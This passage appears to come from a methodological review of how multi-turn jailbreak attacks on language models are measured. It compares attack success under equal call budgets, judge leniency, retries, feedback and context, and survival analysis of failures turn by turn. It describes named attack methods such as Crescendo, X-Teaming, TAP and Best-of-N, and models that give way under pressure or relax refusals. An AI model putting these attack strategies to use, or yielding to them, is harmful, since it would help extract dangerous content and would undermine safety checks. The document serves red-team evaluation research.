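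| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The average gain from two to six turns is about 7 points, and going beyond six turns adds nothing on average. With only 50 requests, an ASR of 8% means four failures, so these gains are uncertain. The test also favours the dialogues in one respect, because the single prompts were the original requests rather than attacks that a trained model had rewritten.

The dialogues also used more calls than the single prompts. If all lengths from two to six turns were equally common, a dialogue used four calls on average, while a single prompt used one. The other three calls could have been used for retries, which can raise the ASR a great deal. When Song and colleagues ran their benchmark dialogues on Llama 3.1 8B five times instead of once, the ASR rose from 68.2% to 91.3% with no added turns. They did not report how four tries of a single prompt would compare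 with a four-turn dialogue.

Their results also depend heavily on the judge. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge, the benchmark's ASR on the DeepSeek model was 83.3%, the highest of the five models tested. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it was 26.6%, the lowest. The order of the other models also changed, with GPT-4.1-mini moving from third most vulnerable to first. When people labelled a sample of the DeepSeek replies, they found that Llama Guard had flagged 60% of the harmless ones, while the GPT judge had missed most of the harmful ones. Changing the judge can therefore reorder models at least as much as changing the number of turns, so it is a serious gap that Conley and Chang do not describe their judge.

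### Separating the attacker's learning from the model's context

With each turn of a conversation, the tester learns more about what the model refuses, and the model's context fills with earlier messages, including anything it has already conceded. Either change could explain a higher failure rate at turn ten.

To separate the effect of the chat history from the effect of their own learning, a tester of a bookshop chatbot could open a new chat for every message while keeping notes on all the earlier replies. Since the chatbot would have no history to draw on, the same message would have the same chance of success in round ten as in round one. If later messages succeeded more often, it would have to be because the tester had written better ones.

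*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) uses this design in 21 scenarios. In one, the tested model reviews conference papers and must not accept a low-scoring paper whose rebuttal the attacker writes. In another, a coding assistant must not reveal a previous user's password. The attacker is a language model that sees all its earlier messages and the replies to them, while the tested model starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five battles per scenario and pairing, for a total of 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. Each round is a separate one-turn conversation, so a battle is a series of retries with a changing attack, not a longer conversation.

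Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of battles, respectively. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3–19.0% for the same design. Across the three models, the hazard was 0.3% in round one, about 1.7% per round in rounds two and three, and 0.5–0.8% per round after that. A constant hazard at the first-round level would have produced an ASR of 4.7% over 15 rounds, but the actual ASR was 11.4%. The later decline in hazard may be another effect of mixed scenarios, since six of the 21 never produced a success.

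An attacker would succeed more often with 15 attempts than with one even if it learned nothing between them, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. With a limit of 15 attempts, attackers that could see the earlier rounds won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers that could not see them won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the tested model approved code that the attacker had already repaired. The true win rate without learning could also be as high as 10%. Even so, retries helped far more when the attacker could learn from earlier rounds.

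Jain and colleagues also tested what happens when the model can remember earlier rounds. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the ASR fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, or from 31 wins to 17 in 54 battles. It fell to 14.8% when the attacker was told that the model would remember. Extra context made these models harder to attack, perhaps because they could recognize a trick that had already failed. But 12 of the 14 wins lost with unchanged instructions came from one scenario, extracting tasks from meeting notes. Memory made almost no difference in the other two. Salmani and Lewis, by contrast, found that safety declined as conversations grew, so the effect of context may depend on whether it contains concessions or failed attacks.

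The choice of scenarios can also change the ranking. Overall, Opus and GPT-5.4 were too close to separate, and both did better than Gemini. In a follow-up with 60 battles per model and scenario, Opus revealed the previous user's password in 38 battles and Gemini in 12. In the conference scenario, Gemini accepted the paper in 47 battles and Opus in none. An evaluator who spent the whole budget on many rounds of one scenario could rank either Opus or Gemini higher, depending on the scenario.

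Using several attackers also helped. Together, the three attacking models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best one alone, but they used three times as many battles. Jain and colleagues did not test whether the best attacker alone would have found as many in the same number of battles.

### What developers report for their own models

System cards, in which developers describe the tests of a new model, now often include both single prompts and dialogues. Two cards from September 2026 show how hard the results are to compare.

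OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of a fixed set of single-prompt attacks that the model refuses. Attacking models wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Such a set can make a newer model look safer than it is, because attacks that work on one model often fail on another. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful series of attack messages, they worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on a different model.

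For dialogue, OpenAI uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and it counts the model as successful at n attempts only if all n attacks fail. This measure equals one minus the attack success rate (ASR) at n attempts, so it accounts for retries. But OpenAI's description doesn't include a limit on turns per attempt, so ten attempts could mean 30 calls or 300.

OpenAI scores its simulated mental-health conversations by the share of the model's replies that are safe. This can hide a high failure rate per conversation. If 1% of replies were unsafe and failures were independent, 18% of twenty-turn conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply.

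Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, the new model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful single prompts, compared with 97.09% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. In dialogue, where a conversation counts as appropriate only if the model behaved appropriately throughout, the new model and Mythos 5 performed about equally well overall. Reviewers also noticed that the new model sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn", a failure that single-prompt tests cannot reveal.

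Anthropic's dialogue test for influence operations, such as networks of fake online personas, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. The description doesn't state a maximum number of turns per conversation for this test either.

A cybersecurity test in the same card limits the attacking model to 400 calls to the tested model. The attacking model can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else, and it decides how to divide the calls between turns and retries. Because the limit covers both, readers know the maximum number of calls an attack could use. They couldn't work this out if the card gave only a number of attempts and no cap on turns.

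### Whether extra turns beat retries

These comparisons are good evidence that evaluators who test only single prompts can rank models wrongly, no matter how many prompts they use. They do not show that using a call for another turn is better than using it for a retry, because each single prompt got one call while each dialogue got several.

Conley and Chang's single-prompt and dialogue ASRs are hard to compare without the missing number of turns. If a tester could retry each single prompt, and each try succeeded independently at the model's single-prompt ASR, the tester would match the dialogue ASR after about five tries for Claude Opus 4.5, seven for Gemini 3 Pro and ten for GPT-5.4. Real retries would succeed less often, because prompts that fail once tend to fail again.

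The dialogues would have beaten even these ideal retries on all three models if the average dialogue attack took 4.3 turns, which would make the two budgets equal. At an average of fifteen turns, retries might have done as well or better. For the three Nova models, a single prompt succeeded more often than a dialogue attack of any length tested. But the two sets of attacks differed in more than length, so a fair comparison requires the same goals, judge and number of target calls for both.

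## Multi-turn attacks compared under equal budgets

An attacker with five turns usually beats an attacker with one prompt, but also gets five times as many calls. The automated attacker in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% of the time with one. Five independent tries at 35% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real tries at the same request are not independent, but the two published figures alone can't show that a conversation beats five retries.

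Extra turns can help an attacker in three ways: they give the attacker more tries, they let the attacker read each reply before writing the next message, and they keep the model's earlier concessions in the conversation. Only the third requires a long conversation, because a tester can get the first two by opening new chats and keeping notes. Unless the aim is to measure the risk in long conversations themselves, they justify their share of the query budget only if the earlier context makes the model more likely to fail.

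### Fifty calls against ten

Zhang and colleagues used MT-JailBench to run five published attacks on the same 159 harmful requests, with the same model writing the messages for each attack. Crescendo writes each message based on the previous reply. Chain of Attack (CoA), Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) and ActorBreaker plan a series of messages in advance and revise the ones that fail. X-Teaming also writes its messages during the conversation, but it follows a strategy from a prepared list and moves to the next one when a strategy fails.

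In the generous setting, each attack kept its original design and could make up to 50 target calls per request. In the restricted setting, each attack could make at most 10 and could not restart after a failed conversation. The table gives the ASR on GPT-5, first according to the judge each attack normally uses, then counting only successes that three different judges all accepted.

| Attack | 50 calls, own judge | 10 calls, own judge | 50 calls, all three judges | 10 calls, all three judges |
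|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

When scored by their own judges, CoA and X-Teaming lost more than 40% of their successes under the smaller budget, and ActorBreaker lost more than half. Crescendo's result changed by about one request. The pattern was similar on the other three models tested, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, where X-Teaming's ASR fell by 16 to 31 percentage points and Crescendo's changed by at most 5.

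Both settings ended every conversation at five turns, so a multi-turn attack with 50 calls could use the remaining calls only for retries and restarts. X-Teaming could try ten strategies in the generous setting and one in the restricted setting, while ActorBreaker could use five different starting points instead of one. Each restart is a new attempt at the same scenario with a different plan, so the larger budget allowed more varied attacks but didn't allow longer conversations.

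The later attempts were also much less productive than the first. If X-Teaming had made five independent attempts of ten calls, each with a 31.8% chance of success, its ASR on GPT-5 would have been 85% instead of 56.6%. This is probably because the vulnerable scenarios fail early, as with the third constructed chatbot.

This favors stopping each attempt early when the goal is to find as many failing scenarios as possible. At these rates, X-Teaming would find 113 failing scenarios with 10,000 calls if it spent 50 on each of 200 scenarios, and 318 if it spent 10 on each of 1,000. This assumes that adding scenarios uses none of the budget, that the new scenarios are as vulnerable as the old ones, and that every attempt uses all its calls. The larger budget per scenario is still the right choice for finding out whether a particular scenario can fail at all.

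In Zhang and colleagues' version, Crescendo repeats a turn only when the judge scores the reply as a refusal, and it never restarts. A conversation with few refusals therefore ends after five turns with most of a 50-call budget unused, so Crescendo's flat result does not show that extra calls are useless.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's and X-Teaming's message writers up to 15 times on each request that had not yet succeeded, with the same rules for retrying. Crescendo's writer followed one fixed strategy, so its runs differed only through random word choice, while X-Teaming's writer got a new strategy for every run. Crescendo's writer reached a high attack success rate within the first few runs and X-Teaming's improved more gradually, but the two ended at comparable levels.

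A list of strategies may thus add less variety than its length suggests, and an evaluator who reports ten strategies per scenario may have done little more than ten random retries. Zhang and colleagues compared the wording of different runs against Llama 3 70B. X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied than Crescendo's, with an average similarity between runs of 0.76 against 0.78. Averaged over all turns, both scored 0.78. X-Teaming's conversations became more similar after the opening message, perhaps because they all had the same goal.

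### How the judge changed the ranking

On GPT-5, FITD ranks second in the first column of results, first in the second column, and last in the other two. Its own judge was much more lenient than the others. On GPT-4o, requiring all three judges to agree reduced FITD's ASR from 86.8% to 17.6%. CoA's judge is also lenient, but it counted less than half as many FITD successes as FITD's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges designed for one attack fit that attack too closely.

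The three judges are not fully independent, because all of them are GPT-4o with different instructions. The stricter figures may also understate how well FITD and CoA perform. An attack stops when its own judge classifies a response as a success, so a lenient judge can end a conversation that might later have succeeded under the other two. Stopping early on false successes would also make an attack appear to need few calls, which may be why FITD lost so little under the smaller budget.

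With ten calls and all three judges, X-Teaming led on GPT-5 and Crescendo led on the other three models. The gaps were 4 to 8 points, which could be chance with 159 requests and one run of each attack. A more robust result is that these two beat the other three attacks on every model. Both write each message in response to the conversation so far, while the others plan ahead. This suggests that feedback matters, though the attacks also differ in other ways.

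### More tries or better feedback

Tries with feedback are easier to compare without a conversation. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks up to 100 target calls for each of 200 harmful requests. Every call opened a new conversation, so the tested model had no context from earlier calls, but the attacker could learn from earlier replies. The paper reports the ASR after each call from 1 to 100 and does not cover multi-turn attacks.

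Best-of-N (BoN) sends randomly altered copies of the request and does not use the answers to revise them. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses a second model to revise its prompts based on the answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP was ahead after 5 calls, with 60.5% against BoN's 43.5%, but after 100 calls BoN was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%. Which attack appears stronger on this model therefore depends on the number of calls allowed.

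The tested model mattered even more than the number of calls. After 100 calls, TAP led on GPT-4o by 85.0% to 54.5%, while BoN led on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 71.0% to 22.5%. Another attack that relies on feedback also did badly on the gpt-oss models. He and colleagues suggest that these models word their refusals so uniformly that an attacker can learn little from them. If so, an evaluator could check how uniform a sample of refusals is before budgeting for an adaptive attack.

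Some attacks cannot use a large budget. CodeAttack consists of eight fixed templates, and the models ran at temperature 0, so calls after the eighth would only repeat earlier results. It still averaged 90.7% across the five tested models, compared with 81.3% for BoN after 100 calls. A few very different prompts can evidently work better than many small variations of one.

Attacks that make the same number of target calls can also differ in how many calls they make to other models. In a second experiment with a limit of 20 target calls, TAP made about 50 calls to its attacking model for each request, while BoN made none. The target calls themselves need careful counting. He et al. count refusals, practice rounds and every reply in a batch toward the budget. Before one of their experiments, Zhang et al. removed a check from FITD that queried the target outside the framework, so FITD may have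 made some uncounted calls in the main comparison.

High ASRs after 100 calls may be inflated, because the judge's false alarms add up over many tries as they do over many turns. An evaluator who increases the number of tries should also recheck the successes, especially the late ones.

### Putting success and cost in one number

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose lowering the ASR according to the number of calls an attack used. They argue that every call to a deployed model gives its monitoring another chance to notice the attack. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

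1 − c × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first, N is the maximum allowed and c is the size of the penalty. With their choice of c = 0.2, a success on the first call scores 1 and a success that used the whole allowance scores 0.8. The discounted ASR is the average score over all requests.

Menon and Cheng tested three attacks on three small open models, using about 100 requests. The first, PAIR, uses an attacking model to revise a prompt over 20 steps. Discounting for the number of steps lowered its ASR from 17% to 13.6% on one model, from 31% to 24.8% on another and from 60% to 48% on the third. Each reduction is exactly one fifth, because every run went through all 20 steps and Menon and Cheng discounted for all of them. The discounted ASR therefore adds no information about PAIR beyond the ordinary ASR.

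Comparisons between attacks are harder to interpret because the discount is a poor guide to the number of calls each attack made. GCG, which uses the model's internal calculations to search for an effective string of characters, had up to 250 steps but lost only 15–16% of its ASR. The size of PAIR's discount implies that N is each attack's own limit, so PAIR's last step brings the same discount as GCG's 250th. GCG also ran for all 250 steps every time, but the discount counted only the steps up to the one that produced its best string.

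The value of c can also decide the ranking. On Mistral 7B, PAIR had an ASR of 31% and PAP, which makes a single attempt, had 25%. The discount lowered PAIR to 24.8%, just behind PAP. With c = 0.19 instead of 0.2, PAIR would have stayed ahead. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting both figures, which at least shows the effect of the penalty.

A more basic problem for dividing a test budget is that the formula scores every failed attack 0, whether it used one call or 250, even though failed attacks use most of the calls when a model is hard to break. A curve of ASR against calls, as in *Fair ASR*, avoids both the arbitrary penalty and this omission, and readers can look up the result for their own budget.

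### A test in which the later phases mattered

In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report a much larger benefit from running an attack to completion. Their attack has five phases, starting with harmless questions and ending with a request for the full harmful content. They tested it with seven harmful goals on each of six models, 42 attacks in total, and then repeated the test without the later phases.

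| Last phase allowed | Turns budgeted | ASR | ASR, complete and usable detail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 4 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Third | 7 | 35.7% | 26.2% |
| Fourth | 9 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| Fifth | 12 | 97.6% | 78.6% |

Retries don't look like an adequate substitute for the later phases here. Three independent attempts with the two-phase version would use the same 12 turns as the full attack but succeed 64% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the full attack.

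However, the shorter versions probably did worse mainly because they lacked the later types of message, not because they had fewer turns. In the full run shown in the table, the average attack lasted only three turns, fewer than the four budgeted for the two-phase version. Shen and colleagues do not count turns that the attacker discarded, so it may have made more calls than this average suggests. The attack jumps to the final phase as soon as the model begins to reveal enough, so most successes skipped much of the planned conversation.

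The scoring also favours the later phases. A reply counts as a success only if it passes the checklist for the final phase, and a two-phase attack reaches that checklist only when the model reveals a lot early. Some of the low ASR in the first two rows therefore comes from the test's design.

The 97.6% is also uncertain. The attacker saw the judges' scores while it worked, and in a small pilot the judges wrongly flagged about 36% of 14 safe replies. Each shortened version ran only once. The full attack ran three times, and its rate of complete and usable answers ranged from 66.7% to 78.6%, so the last two rows of the table are too close to separate. The jump between the second and third rows is too large to be chance, but attributing it to depth would require a repeat with equal calls and the same scoring at every phase.

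### How much of a successful conversation is needed afterwards

After a multi-turn attack succeeds, an evaluator can leave out some of the earlier turns to test how much they contributed. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) did this with conversations of up to five turns. They took the attacker's messages from a successful conversation and sent only the last one in a new chat. If that did not reach the original harmfulness score, they tried the last two, then the last three, and so on. They kept the wording of the messages the same, but the tested model wrote new replies each time.

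The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that, when replayed in a new chat, reach the original score within a small tolerance. In one five-turn example, the judge's scores on a scale of 1 to 5 were 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. In a new chat, the last message scored 4 and the last two scored 5. The effective horizon was therefore two messages, or 40% of the conversation.

In 111 successful five-turn conversations between X-Teaming and Llama 3.3 70B, the attack needed an average of 51% of its messages, or about two and a half. A different attack, which used an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning, gave similar results on a smaller Llama model. In two-turn conversations, more than half of the successes needed only the last message.

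Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that half the calls were wasted and that shorter conversations would have found the same failures. Short replays show that the model needed little context, but they start only after the attacker has found the messages that work, and the attacker may have needed the earlier turns to find them. If the bookshop tester learned from the first three replies that asking about the gardener was promising, that question might work in a new chat, but the tester would not have thought of it there.

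Even the claim about context is less certain than the average makes it seem, because each replay length was tried only once. If earlier messages made no difference, and every replay, long or short, had a 20% chance of reaching the original score, no replay would succeed in a third of five-turn conversations. In the rest, the shortest successful replay would average 51% of the conversation, the same as the measured figure. Counting the conversations with no successful replay would help test this explanation, as would running several replays of each length, which Wei and colleagues suggest as an improvement.

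In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead removed one earlier exchange at a time. They kept the rest of the conversation, including the attacker's final message, and had the model write a new final reply. In successful attacks, removing an exchange made the final reply safe in 47.1% of cases. This figure probably overstates how often an exchange was necessary, because a new reply might sometimes be safe even with nothing removed. Regenerating the final reply with the full history as a control would measure how often that happens.

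They also removed exchanges from failed attacks, and the final reply became harmful in 5.9% of cases. Some of those reversals may be random, but others may have occurred because the removed exchanges had made the model more cautious. Earlier turns can therefore make an attack less likely to succeed, as they did when Jain and colleagues let their tested models remember previous rounds.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in ordinary conversations, too, models often answer real users' follow-up questions about as well with a shortened history as with the full one. Many follow-ups contain enough instruction for the model to answer without the earlier turns.

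### Comparisons that would isolate each cause

Evaluators can separate the effects of tries, feedback and context by running four versions of a test on the same scenarios, with the same judge and number of target calls.

| Version | Attacker sees earlier replies | Tested model sees earlier exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retries | No | No |
| Adaptive retries | Yes | No |
| Scripted dialogue | No | Yes |
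| Live dialogue | Yes | Yes |

The rise in attack success rate (ASR) from one blind attempt to ten measures the effect of more tries. The difference in ASR between adaptive and blind retries at ten calls measures the effect of feedback. The difference between live dialogue and adaptive retries, also at ten calls, measures the effect of context for an attacker that can respond to the model's replies. Scripted dialogue shows whether context still helps when the attacker can't respond to those replies.

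Parts of this design already exist. Jain and colleagues ran both kinds of retry and found a large benefit from feedback. BoN is close to blind retries and TAP is close to adaptive retries, although the two methods also differ in how they write their prompts.

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He and colleagues tested single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on the same requests. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the adaptive single-prompt attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 71% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B, while the multi-turn attack ActorAttack succeeded 37% of the time. On gpt-oss-20b, ActorAttack did better, succeeding 35% of the time compared with 4% for AutoDAN-Turbo. The two attacks use different methods and may have made different numbers of calls to the target model, so the context built up over a conversation may not explain these differences.

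*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) also found that whether live single prompts or live conversations worked better depended on the task and the model. But later turns always revealed some failures that the first turn had missed. An evaluator who wants to cover as many kinds of failure as possible might therefore include some conversations even when single prompts have the higher ASR.

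A test for context that takes fewer queries is to send the same message twice, once at the end of a conversation and once in a new chat. CoA does this at each turn to decide whether to continue. The result can mislead, because a message written for a conversation may make no sense outside it. Asking why the gardener is missing would fail in a new chat, but a tester could put the relevant facts into a single question. *M2S* similarly converted human testers' conversations into single prompts, which succeeded up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the originals. Some of the apparent effect of conversation therefore comes from information that could fit in one message.

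A budget of 10,000 calls is enough to run the full comparison on 250 scenarios, with ten calls per scenario in each version. If the ASRs are near 50% and the outcomes for the same scenario in two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the test can measure the difference in ASR between those versions to within about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is precise enough to detect effects as large as the ones above, but not to rank attacks that are nearly equal.

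In each version, the attacker should know whether the model can see earlier exchanges, because the attack success rate in Jain and colleagues' test changed when they told the attacker this. Ten turns may also be too few for context to have its full effect. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, the share of safe replies was lower at the fifty-first reply than at the sixth.

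## Failure rates measured turn by turn

Salmani and Lewis could compare the sixth reply with the fifty-first because all of their conversations ran to the same length. In most test records, conversations vary in length because they end when they fail or reach the turn cap, and the cap may change partway through a project. Kaplan-Meier estimation, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, combines such records into a single survival curve.

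### Ten conversations with two turn caps

Suppose the bookshop tester holds five conversations capped at four turns, then gets a bigger budget and holds five more capped at ten. The table gives invented results.

| Conversation | Turn cap | Last turn | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Failure |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Reached the cap |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Reached the cap |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Reached the cap |
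| 5 | 4 | 4 | Reached the cap |
| 6 | 10 | 3 | Failure |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | Failure |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | Failure |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | Reached the cap |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Reached the cap |

Four of the ten conversations failed, but 40% underestimates the chance that the chatbot gives away an ending by turn ten. That figure counts conversations 2 to 5 as safe through turn ten, when the tester watched them for only four turns. Dropping every conversation that didn't fail would leave four failures in four conversations, or 100%. Dropping only conversations 2 to 5 for being too short would leave four failures in six conversations, or 67%. That is still too high, because conversation 1 had the same short cap and stays in the sample only because it failed.

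The Kaplan-Meier method uses each conversation for as long as it lasted. At every turn with a failure, it multiplies the survival curve by 1 − d/n, with n and d as in the table.

| Turn | Still running (n) | Failures (d) | Hazard | Share without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 11% | 80% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 40% |

The estimated risk by turn ten is therefore 60%. The curve first drops to 50% survival or less at turn eight, which is the median time to failure. The four observed failures came at turn 4.75 on average, but that average leaves out the six conversations that had not failed.

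Ten conversations give only a rough estimate. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for the variance of the curve, is

S(t)² × the sum of d/[n(n − d)] over all turns up to t.

The standard error in this example is 21 percentage points. About 91% of the variance comes from turn six, when only four conversations were still running, and turn eight, when only three were. Adding more four-turn conversations would hardly reduce the standard error.

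The method assumes that the conversations stopped at turn four would have been as likely to fail later as the ones that continued. That is reasonable if the tester fixed both caps in advance and used similar scenarios in both batches. If the tester instead gave up on conversations that looked unpromising, the remaining ones would be unusually likely to fail, and the estimate would be too high.

### Nine models under pressure to change their answers

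*Time-To-Inconsistency* applies survival analysis to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each conversation starts with one of 700 questions from 39 subjects. If the model answers correctly, it then receives up to eight messages that push it to change its answer, such as "Are you sure?", a claim of expertise or cheerful agreement with a wrong answer. The conversation counts as failed at the model's first wrong answer. Because these failures are factual inconsistencies, they are only indirect evidence of how soon a model would produce harmful output.

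The data cover 36,951 turns. The paper does not give the number of conversations, but nine models and 700 questions allow at most 6,300. Since no conversation had more than nine turns, counting the original question, there must have been at least 4,100 conversations.

The hazard for conversation i at turn t is

hᵢ(t) = P(Tᵢ = t | Tᵢ ≥ t, Xᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the turn of the first wrong answer and Xᵢ stands for the covariates, the recorded facts about the conversation so far. Four covariates are simple: the length of the message, the subject area, the difficulty of the question and which model is answering. The other three measure drift, or how far the conversation moves in meaning. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the drift between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists. One measure compares each user message with the previous one, another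 compares it with the whole conversation so far, and the last is a running total of the first.

The paper fits several kinds of model to these data. In a Cox model, hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β·Xᵢ), all conversations share a baseline hazard h₀(t) that can differ from turn to turn, and each covariate multiplies it by a fixed factor. In accelerated failure time models, the covariates instead stretch or shrink the time to failure. In both kinds, an abrupt change between consecutive messages is associated with much earlier failure, with a Cox hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. A larger running total of drift is associated with later failure, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, and the paper suggests that language models adapt to a conversation that keeps drifting.

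There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The eight follow-ups are nearly fixed sentences, so the drift between them partly reflects their order, and some may be more persuasive than others. The running total also grows with every turn, so if the accelerated failure time models add up drift only until the conversation fails, early failures will have low totals because they were short. One of these models had a prediction error of 0.000 at round eight, which is hard to believe unless the covariates encoded how long each conversation had lasted. The paper also reports the opposite of a protective effect, since the quarter of conversations with the most total drift had a median survival of only 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations.

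The timing of the failures is more useful for planning a test. Of 140 conversations held back for testing, 88 failed within eight rounds, at round 5.7 on average. A constant hazard of 11.6% per round would produce the same number of failures, but at round 3.9 on average. The actual failures came later, so the hazard must have risen. Mixing easy and hard questions cannot explain the rise, because mixing lowers the pooled hazard over time. But if the messages always came in the same order, the later ones may have been harder to resist, and conversation length may have had no effect. The held-back set is also oddly small, since a fifth of all the conversations would have been more than 800.

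### Rising totals and rising hazards

The share of conversations that have failed can never fall from one turn to the next, because failed conversations stay in the count. If the hazard is constant, with 1% of the conversations still running failing at each turn, the total is 1% after one turn, 4.9% after five and 9.6% after ten. To test whether later turns are more dangerous, an evaluator has to divide the new failures at each turn by the number of conversations still running when that turn began.

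Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, had a simulated user hold 6,300 conversations with seven older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2. They capped the conversations at five, six or seven turns, and a second model judged whether each one contained harmful output. The share that did was 5.7% at a cap of five, 6.7% at six and 7.9% at seven. Jindal and colleagues conclude that harm "steadily increases with conversation length". A constant hazard of 1.17% per turn would give almost the same figures (5.7%, 6.8% and 7.9%). A hazard rising in proportion to the turn number would give about 4.8%, 6.7% and 8.8%. That fits less well, but with around 2,100 conversations per cap, the difference could be due to chance.

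The three rates do not lie on one curve, because the simulated user paced itself to the number of turns it had, starting with harmless messages and becoming more direct towards the end. The fifth turn was therefore the final attempt in a five-turn conversation but still part of the build-up in a seven-turn one. The judge recorded the turn at which each failure happened, and Jindal and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could calculate the hazard separately for each cap.

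In another study the hazard clearly falls. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four open models. Each attack stopped only when it succeeded or reached the cap of eight turns. The attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time, and the successes took 3.3 turns on average. If the hazard had been constant, they would have taken 3.7.

In the published counts, 2,926 attacks were still running after five turns, and 21.9% of those succeeded by turn eight. On average, a running attack had about a 17% chance of succeeding on each of the first five turns and about an 8% chance on each of the last three. Differences between scenarios and models may explain the whole decline. Success rates ranged from 48% on gpt-oss-120b to 81% on Qwen 2.5 7B, so attacks on the more vulnerable models left the pool faster.

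The average of 3.3 turns understates how many target calls an attack uses. Failed attacks were 30% of the total but used about half of all turns. The count also leaves out exchanges that the attacker discarded after a refusal, up to two per attack, although each used a target call.

Ozmen and Majumdar also show how easily conversation length can be mistaken for another signal. They trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones by the path each conversation took through semantic space. The classifiers ranked a success above a failure 99% of the time, but mostly because successful attacks were shorter and so had shorter paths. When they cut every conversation to its first six turns, this fell to between 65% and 70%. A similar effect could explain the near-perfect predictions at round eight in *Time-To-Inconsistency*.

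The hazard can also rise and then fall. *TAF-MED* reports rates of unsafe medical guidance that were highest at the second of three turns, but these rates include conversations that had already failed. Of the 2,521 conversations with unsafe guidance at turn two, 495 were safe again at turn three. Counting only first failures, the hazard is 26% at turn one, about 53% at turn two and about 17% at turn three. With 4,000 conversations, the rise at turn two is far too large to be chance. The follow-ups were fixed in advance, so the rise cannot come from an attacker learning from the replies. It may come from the wording, because the simulated patients first asked for medication directly and then rephrased the request, for instance as a hypothetical question.

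Pooling can hide such differences between models. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, a failure means taking a small reward early instead of waiting for a larger one. Of 84,540 runs, 6.2% failed at the first of 20 steps and 17.6% had failed by the end, so the average hazard after the first step was about 0.7% per step. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had an almost flat hazard, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, but Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the run, which a ten-step test might have missed.

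### Ten-turn survival after safety training

Survival curves can also show how much safety training helps. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, before and after training on multi-turn dialogues. Their benchmark has 3,227 dialogues of one to ten turns. A judge scored the safety of each reply from −3 to 3, and a dialogue counted as failed at its first score below 2.

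By this standard, ten-turn survival was 4% before training and 71% after. However, the judge is instructed to score a bare refusal 0 or 1, so unhelpful refusals count as failures at this threshold. The table gives the results for other thresholds.

| A reply fails if it scores below | Ten-turn survival before training | Ten-turn survival after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 74% |
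| 2 | 4% | 71% |
| 3 | 2% | 42% |

A red team would care most about the top row, because negative scores indicate risky or harmful content. The improvement is large at every threshold, but the absolute risk after training ranges from 20% to 58% depending on how strict the evaluator is.

The ten-turn figures do not show how the hazard changes from turn to turn. In the top row, a constant hazard of 21% per turn would leave 9% of dialogues without a failure, and a constant 2.2% would leave 80%. The full curves show when failures happened but not why. The benchmark introduces harmful requests at different points after a safe opening, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that later messages in their dialogues are also stronger attacks. A drop at turn six could therefore mean that the model had weakened or that the harmful request came at that turn.

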